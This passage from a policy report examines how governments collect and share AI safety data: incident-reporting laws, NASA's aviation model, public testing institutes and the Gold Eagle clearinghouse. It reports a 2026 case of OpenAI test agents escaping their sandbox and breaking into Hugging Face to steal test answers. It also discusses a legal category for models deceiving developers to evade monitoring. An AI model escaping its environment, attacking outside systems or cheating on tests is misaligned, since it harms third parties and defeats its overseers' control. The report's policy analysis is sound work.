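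Money may threaten evaluators' independence more than friendship does. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it could lose sales if its evaluators alarmed its customers. Anthropic acknowledges that the industry has no settled way to pay for independent evaluation, and no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

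## What can a government intermediary do that a private one cannot?

A government intermediary is a public body that receives safety-relevant data and decides who else may see or use it. Unlike a private body, it can order developers to report incidents and promise not to penalise people who admit mistakes. Governments may also find it easier to test rival companies' models and to pay for data that everyone can use, although private organisations do some of both.

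### Ordering companies to report

California's SB 53 has required developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 will impose similar duties from January 2027. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that all three laws define these incidents identically. The definition has four categories:

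1. Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk comes about, meaning that more than 50 people die or suffer serious injury, or that the damage exceeds $1 billion.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and it must show a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

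Only the fourth category can apply to an event that harms nobody.

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, sets deadlines for these reports.

| | US state laws | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
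| Must the event cause harm? | Yes, except in some cases where a model deceives its developer | Usually, but a serious cybersecurity breach also counts |
| When is the first report due? | California: 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York: 72 hours | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for most other harm |
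| What must it contain? | Little more than the date, the reason the event qualifies and a short description | The harm, the chain of events, the model, the developer's response and the root cause, with updates as the developer learns more |
| Who can see it? | California exempts reports from public-records requests and will publish anonymous yearly summaries from 2027 | The AI Office, which must protect trade secrets. The EU can share reports with other countries under confidentiality agreements |

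If thieves stole a model's weights but nobody got hurt, the state laws would not require the developer to report it, while the EU code would require a report within five days. Neither would require a report of Air Canada's chatbot error.

Illinois also requires large developers to undergo yearly independent audits from 2028, which could reveal incidents that a developer missed or chose not to report.

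### The breach of Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI said its own agents were responsible. It had been testing the hacking abilities of agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model. The agents escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face to get the test answers. Hugging Face said the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and credentials, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026).

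OpenAI arguably had no duty under the state laws to tell anyone. The breach injured nobody and caused limited financial harm, so only the category on deception could apply. Arnold and Llerena go through its conditions:

- **Did the models deceive OpenAI?** They bypassed its restrictions and tried to pass the test with stolen answers, but public accounts do not show whether they tried to hide this.
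- **Did it happen outside a test designed to provoke it?** Arguably. OpenAI wanted to measure hacking skill in a closed environment and apparently did not expect an attack on a real company.
- **Did it show a materially greater risk of catastrophe?** This is the hardest condition to meet. Better hacking skills raise the risk, but so do most improvements in a model's abilities.

Under the law, therefore, a developer has no duty to report until it knows whether its model deceived it. Often only an investigation could establish that, but the report is supposed to help the authorities decide whether to investigate.

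OpenAI published a summary voluntarily, but in late July outsiders still did not know how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions the agents had, or how their safeguards differed from those of public models. They also did not know how long OpenAI took to notice and stop the agents, whether it had seen similar behaviour before, or when it would restart the tests. A report under California's law would have answered few of these questions even if OpenAI had been obliged to file one.

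The EU code fits the case better because it counts cyberattacks among serious breaches. But the AI Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, and one of the two OpenAI models was unreleased.

Arnold and Llerena would instead require reports of events that change what the government or the public should believe about a risk, such as an unexpected ability to attack computer systems. An agency would have the power to refine the rules, ask for details and investigate. A developer could send a brief notice during an emergency and a full account later.

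Their test would have covered the Hugging Face breach, but companies can exploit a test this vague. Wei and Heim give the example of American carmakers, which had to give regulators documents about safety defects under unclear requirements. The carmakers denied that defects existed or that the problems were related to safety. One later recalled vehicles for the same problems the regulator had identified. An AI law could combine the broad test with a list of events that always count, including stolen weights and any attack by a model on an outside organisation.

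### Does compulsory reporting reduce harm?

Wei and Heim compared how nine American industries report incidents: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. Eight have reporting systems beyond independent databases like the AI Incident Database.

Legal requirements produce reports. By one estimate, manufacturers file 90% of the reports in the US drug regulator's central database because they have to by law. If they didn't, few members of the public would report in their place. In a European Commission poll, 81% of Europeans who had a problem with a product said they told the shop or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and only 10% told a government agency. An AI regulator that relied on users to come forward would likewise miss most of the complaints that companies receive.

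The best evidence that reporting reduces harm comes from data breaches. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari, which found that complaints of identity theft fell by an average of 10.1% where companies had to report breaches to the state attorney general. Companies may have taken more care because they knew they would have to report any breach.

The same study shows that the definition matters. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, so companies did not report them even when thieves had also stolen the encryption key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole. An AI developer could similarly use the condition about catastrophic risk to avoid reporting incidents.

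### How NASA collects pilots' mistakes

In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, responded by inviting pilots to report their mistakes. Many hesitated to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 the space agency NASA, which does not regulate airlines, took over the collection of reports. The Aviation Safety Reporting System works like this:

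1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or cabin crew member sends NASA an account of what went wrong, with contact details on a separate part of the form.
2. NASA's analysts read the report and may call the reporter to ask questions. If they find an urgent hazard, they warn the FAA without naming anyone.
3. NASA returns the contact details to the reporter and removes anything else that could identify the people involved.
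4. The account goes into a database that anyone can search.

The FAA has also agreed not to fine a person or suspend their licence for a violation they reported to NASA within ten days, though it can still record the violation if it learns of it from another source. This protection applies only if the violation was unintentional and the person had not committed another in the previous five years, and it does not cover accidents or crimes.

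NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System had received more than two million reports by 2023 and now gets roughly 100,000 a year. NASA says it has never revealed a reporter's identity. Wei and Heim conclude that the system has helped the industry learn, partly because it collects information that no other source provides.

The number of crashes the system has prevented is harder to estimate. Flying has become far safer since 1976, but aircraft, warning systems and training have improved too. The number of reports is also a poor measure of how often something happens, because a pilot who fears a penalty has more reason to file than one who made the same mistake unnoticed.

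### Would pilots' protection suit AI developers?

Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems both help an industry learn and hold companies to account, because fear of punishment discourages honest reports. Regulators usually collect compulsory reports, while agencies with no power to punish are better placed to collect voluntary ones. A regulator may also not want more reports, since a rising count can make it look as if it is failing.

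A voluntary system would be particularly useful for near misses. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported incidents harmed nobody. A law that covers only harmful events would miss the lessons from incidents like these.

But copying the aviation system does not guarantee success. The US rail regulator set up a similar scheme and had NASA run it, yet by 2022 only 23 of about 800 railway companies had joined. Some had left because they thought the scheme did not work.

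AI developers may behave more like the railways. Wei and Heim note that competition makes them reluctant to share technical details, and that they have almost no labour unions, which help run some of the FAA's other voluntary schemes. AI also causes harm in many industries, so a user might not know where to send a report. The US Coast Guard solves that problem for spills and transport accidents by running a single contact point that forwards each report to the right agency.

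The more basic difference is what people stand to lose. A pilot fears losing a licence, and the FAA can remove that fear by promising not to take it away. AI engineers have no licence to lose, and their employers mainly fear lawsuits, which an agency's promise cannot stop. An AI reporting system would therefore also need a legal privilege for its reports. An engineer could then tell a non-regulatory agency such as NIST that an AI agent had nearly deleted a customer's records, and the customer's lawyers could not demand the report.

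### Testing rival companies' models

Governments can also create data by testing models themselves. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release. The institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, CAISI also leads a group of agencies that tests models for national security risks, with more than ten taking part by May 2026. Some of these agencies have expertise, for example in nuclear weapons, that a private tester would struggle to match.

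The UK AI Security Institute has similar voluntary agreements. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT agent that could together let an attacker take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. It also said the UK institute had sent it more than a dozen detailed reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse.

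A public tester can also combine results from companies that would not show them to each other. In the 2026 Gray Swan contest, only the two governments' institutes received the successful attacks on every model. The British institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) drew on tests of more than 30 models and gave general findings without naming the models, so customers learned how safeguards were changing across the industry but not which product to avoid.

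Neither institute can force a developer to take part, and a developer could withdraw if it disliked the results. In most of their known successes, the institutes told a company about flaws in its own systems. Neither has announced a regular system for warning one developer about a jailbreak found in another's model, though both are well placed to run one.

### Gold Eagle handles a different kind of flaw

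In July 2026 the US government opened a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle. It deals mainly with flaws that AI finds in ordinary software, not with flaws in AI models, such as jailbreaks. A letter released by the Senate Commerce Committee (2026) gives an example of such software flaws. In October, AI uncovered serious, decades-old flaws in PHP, software that runs millions of websites, and some governments and companies shut their sites down to fix them.

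When someone finds a flaw in PHP, its maintainers must write a fix and a huge number of website owners must install it. A central body can help by deciding what is urgent and alerting people. A jailbreak in a hosted model needs a different response because only the developer has to act.

In the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's agents escaped by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw, the kind Gold Eagle was built to handle. Their decision to attack another company was a failure of the AI system, and other developers would want to know about it for a different reason.

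According to the White House (2026), an executive order of 2 June created Gold Eagle. The Treasury runs it with the cybersecurity agency CISA and the Pentagon, and participation is voluntary. Staff check whether a reported flaw is real, remove duplicates, decide which flaws matter most and help distribute fixes.

Gold Eagle does not collect incident reports either. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a law firm's guide, advises companies to keep reporting active attacks through existing channels. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) points out that the clearinghouse also does not change the order's separate process for frontier models.

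Gold Eagle was receiving reports when it launched, but a month later outsiders could not tell how much it had achieved. Moussouris, a specialist in disclosing software flaws, told Cybersecurity Dive that the government should record a baseline now so that people can later judge whether the programme helped (*AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, 2026). The same advice would apply to the Frontier Model Forum's exchange.

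### The planned centre for AI threats

The federal AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed an information sharing and analysis centre for AI. It would be closer to what AI developers need because it could cover weaknesses in models as well as attacks that use AI. It would also be the first such centre for a technology rather than an industry.

In February 2026, CISA official Nick Andersen said that a draft plan for an AI information-sharing center was still moving between agencies. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) quotes him as wanting the right balance "between government and industry leadership". He gave no launch date, and the government had not announced an opening by early December.

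IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues for using the existing information-sharing centres (ISACs) rather than creating a new one. IT-ISAC runs the technology industry's centre, so it would prefer not to have a new competitor. But its argument is reasonable for threats such as AI-written scam emails, which a bank needs to hear about from the centre it already uses. The existing centres are less suitable for jailbreaks, because few of their members could fix one.

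### Buying data and giving it away

A government could pay for safety data and let everyone use it. The economist Michael Kremer proposed something similar for inventions in *Patent Buyouts* (1998). He took the idea from France, which in 1839 bought the rights to the daguerreotype, an early photographic process, and made it free to use.

The difficulty is deciding what to pay. An inventor will exaggerate a patent's value, and officials may not know any better. Kremer's answer was to ask other companies, in a way that gives them a reason to answer honestly:

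1. The government invites companies to bid for the patent in a sealed auction.
2. It offers the inventor the price that the auction sets, plus a markup, because an invention is usually worth more to society than to any one company. The inventor can refuse.
3. In most cases, the government buys the patent and lets everyone use the invention.
4. In a few cases, chosen at random, the highest bidder gets the patent and has to pay for it.

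The random sales give companies a reason to bid truthfully. Without them, bidders would never have to pay, so they could name any figure. If the winner pays the second-highest bid, a company does best to bid what the patent is worth to it, because a lower bid could lose it a bargain and a higher one could make it overpay.

The earlier example of six developers shows why the markup matters. Suppose an independent tester spends $5 million on a jailbreak corpus that is worth $2 million to each developer, and each bids that amount. If the government paid double the bid, or $4 million, the tester would lose $1 million. To cover the tester's costs, the government would have to pay at least two and a half times the bid. It could pay up to six times the bid without exceeding the corpus's combined value to the developers, which is $12 million.

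The right markup for nonrival data depends on how many organisations can use the data. A fixed markup suited to the average patent would underpay for data that many developers need and overpay for a record that helps only one.

Kremer's auction also assumes that bidders can examine what is for sale. Bidders can read a patent because patent offices publish it, but sellers won't reveal a jailbreak before it is sold. A government tester could run a seller's corpus of jailbreaks on each bidder's model and tell that bidder only how many prompts worked. Collusion is another problem, since a seller could secretly pay one of the few likely bidders to push up the price.

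A government that buys safety data should not release all of it to everyone. It should share working jailbreaks only with developers that can keep them secure. It should keep evaluation questions secret, because publishing them would ruin them, and run the test for free. Incident records are best suited to public release, since the government could remove private details and publish the rest.

Paying in advance is simpler for data that does not exist yet, and it also avoids the information paradox. A government can describe the test it wants, ask several firms for a price and choose one. The UK institute did something like this in November 2024, when it offered bounties for new tests of dangerous abilities in AI agents. A government could still end up with a poor test, so part of the payment should depend on whether independent experts find the test useful.

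Buyouts would make more sense for collections that already exist, such as a red-team firm's archive or an insurer's claims. Paying companies a fixed sum for each incident record would be riskier, because they could earn money by reporting trivial events.

### Leaks and weak capacity

A central store of unfixed flaws is a tempting target. Moussouris warned that hackers who broke into Gold Eagle's database could "hit the bug jackpot all in one place". In January 2024, intruders got into a government system, run by CISA, that held chemical plants' security plans, although the agency found no evidence that they took anything.

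An intermediary can limit the damage by collecting less data. To compare models, a government needs success rates and severity scores but not the jailbreaks themselves. It could also delete the details of a flaw once the developer has fixed it.

Several experts doubt that Gold Eagle has the staff for its work. Moussouris said the Carnegie Mellon University group handling its reports had too few analysts, and that researchers trusted the Treasury less than they trusted CISA. Alex Stamos, a security executive, thought the government should rebuild CISA, which has lost many of its staff and partnerships, instead of starting a new programme. His company sells AI security tools, so he may prefer to leave the work to the private sector.

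The federal government's AI task force, set up in autumn 2026, has a similar gap. Geller (2026) reports in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that the task force left out CISA, and that experts think this could hamper its work with companies that run critical infrastructure. State agencies may also struggle to understand the reports they receive. California's reports go to its emergency services office, which is better known for handling wildfires and earthquakes than for work on AI.

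### Public records and spying

Anyone can request documents from US federal agencies. Public-records law exempts confidential business information, and the 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act protects some of what companies report, but a developer may not know in advance whether its report qualifies. A clear exemption like California's removes that doubt. The exemption also keeps useful facts from the public, which is a good reason to publish yearly summaries.

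Companies also worry about what other parts of government might do with a report. In July 2026 a cybersecurity lawyer warned that reporting flaws to Gold Eagle could expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits (Pape, 2026, *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*). A new federal council for discussing threats to infrastructure has not eased such fears. It lacks the liability protections its predecessor gave participants, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*.

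An intelligence agency might also want to use a flaw instead of fixing it. The US National Security Agency (NSA) kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for years. Its method for exploiting the flaw leaked, and in 2017 criminals used it in an attack that disrupted British hospitals. Since 2021, China has required companies to report software flaws to the government within 48 hours. Researchers at the Atlantic Council, an American policy institute, found that China's intelligence services could get access to the reports.

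The NSA's director is among the officials responsible for Gold Eagle, and the Director of National Intelligence chairs the AI task force. A foreign developer would have reason to hesitate to submit reports, though these roles don't show that either official will misuse them. This includes reports of jailbreaks, since an agency might keep quiet about one that worked on a model another government used. A receiving body would be easier to trust if it were outside the intelligence services and publicly promised to pass every flaw to whoever can fix it.

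### Do reporting duties discourage voluntary sharing?

The Frontier Model Forum warns that reporting duties could discourage voluntary sharing. For example, if a warning from Google about a serious flaw in one of OpenAI's models triggered a 72-hour reporting deadline, OpenAI's lawyers might prefer not to receive such warnings.

This should rarely happen under the current state laws, because the definition is so narrow that almost no jailbreak would meet it. The warning becomes more serious if legislators adopt the broader test that Arnold and Llerena want. Legislators could then exempt information that a developer receives through a recognised exchange, unless it concerns an event that has already harmed someone. Without that exception, a company could hide an incident by sharing it with a rival first.

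Aviation suggests that mandatory and voluntary reporting can work together. Airlines must report serious accidents to one government agency, while crews can voluntarily report their own mistakes to another, NASA. The line between what must be reported and what is voluntary is fairly clear.

The Forum also objects to deadlines that assume a developer has already found the root cause of an incident. This is a fair criticism of any law that demands a full explanation within days, but the EU code allows a short first report and a fuller one later. The Forum's point that governments need people who can act on reports is harder to answer, given the state of CISA.

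### Bills before Congress

No general federal requirement makes AI developers report safety incidents. Two bills from 2024 would have taken a voluntary approach, but both lapsed when that Congress ended. Senators Warner and Tillis's bill would have created a public database of AI security and safety incidents, including near misses. Representative Ross's bill would have had NIST add AI flaws to its existing database of software flaws and study voluntary incident reporting.

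H.R. 9333, the voluntary bill that McGregor supports, faces a similar deadline. If it is not enacted before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

The administration may act first. On 12 November, its AI task force discussed how to get banks, energy companies and emergency services to disclose AI-powered attacks "without fear of legal consequences", according to The Express Tribune's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). EconoTimes reports that the task force also discussed national standards for how developers report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information.

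The task force adopted no rule at that meeting. It could recommend a reporting form or a place to send reports without waiting for Congress. The administration could also promise that federal regulators would not use the reports to seek penalties, but keeping them out of private lawsuits would require a law.
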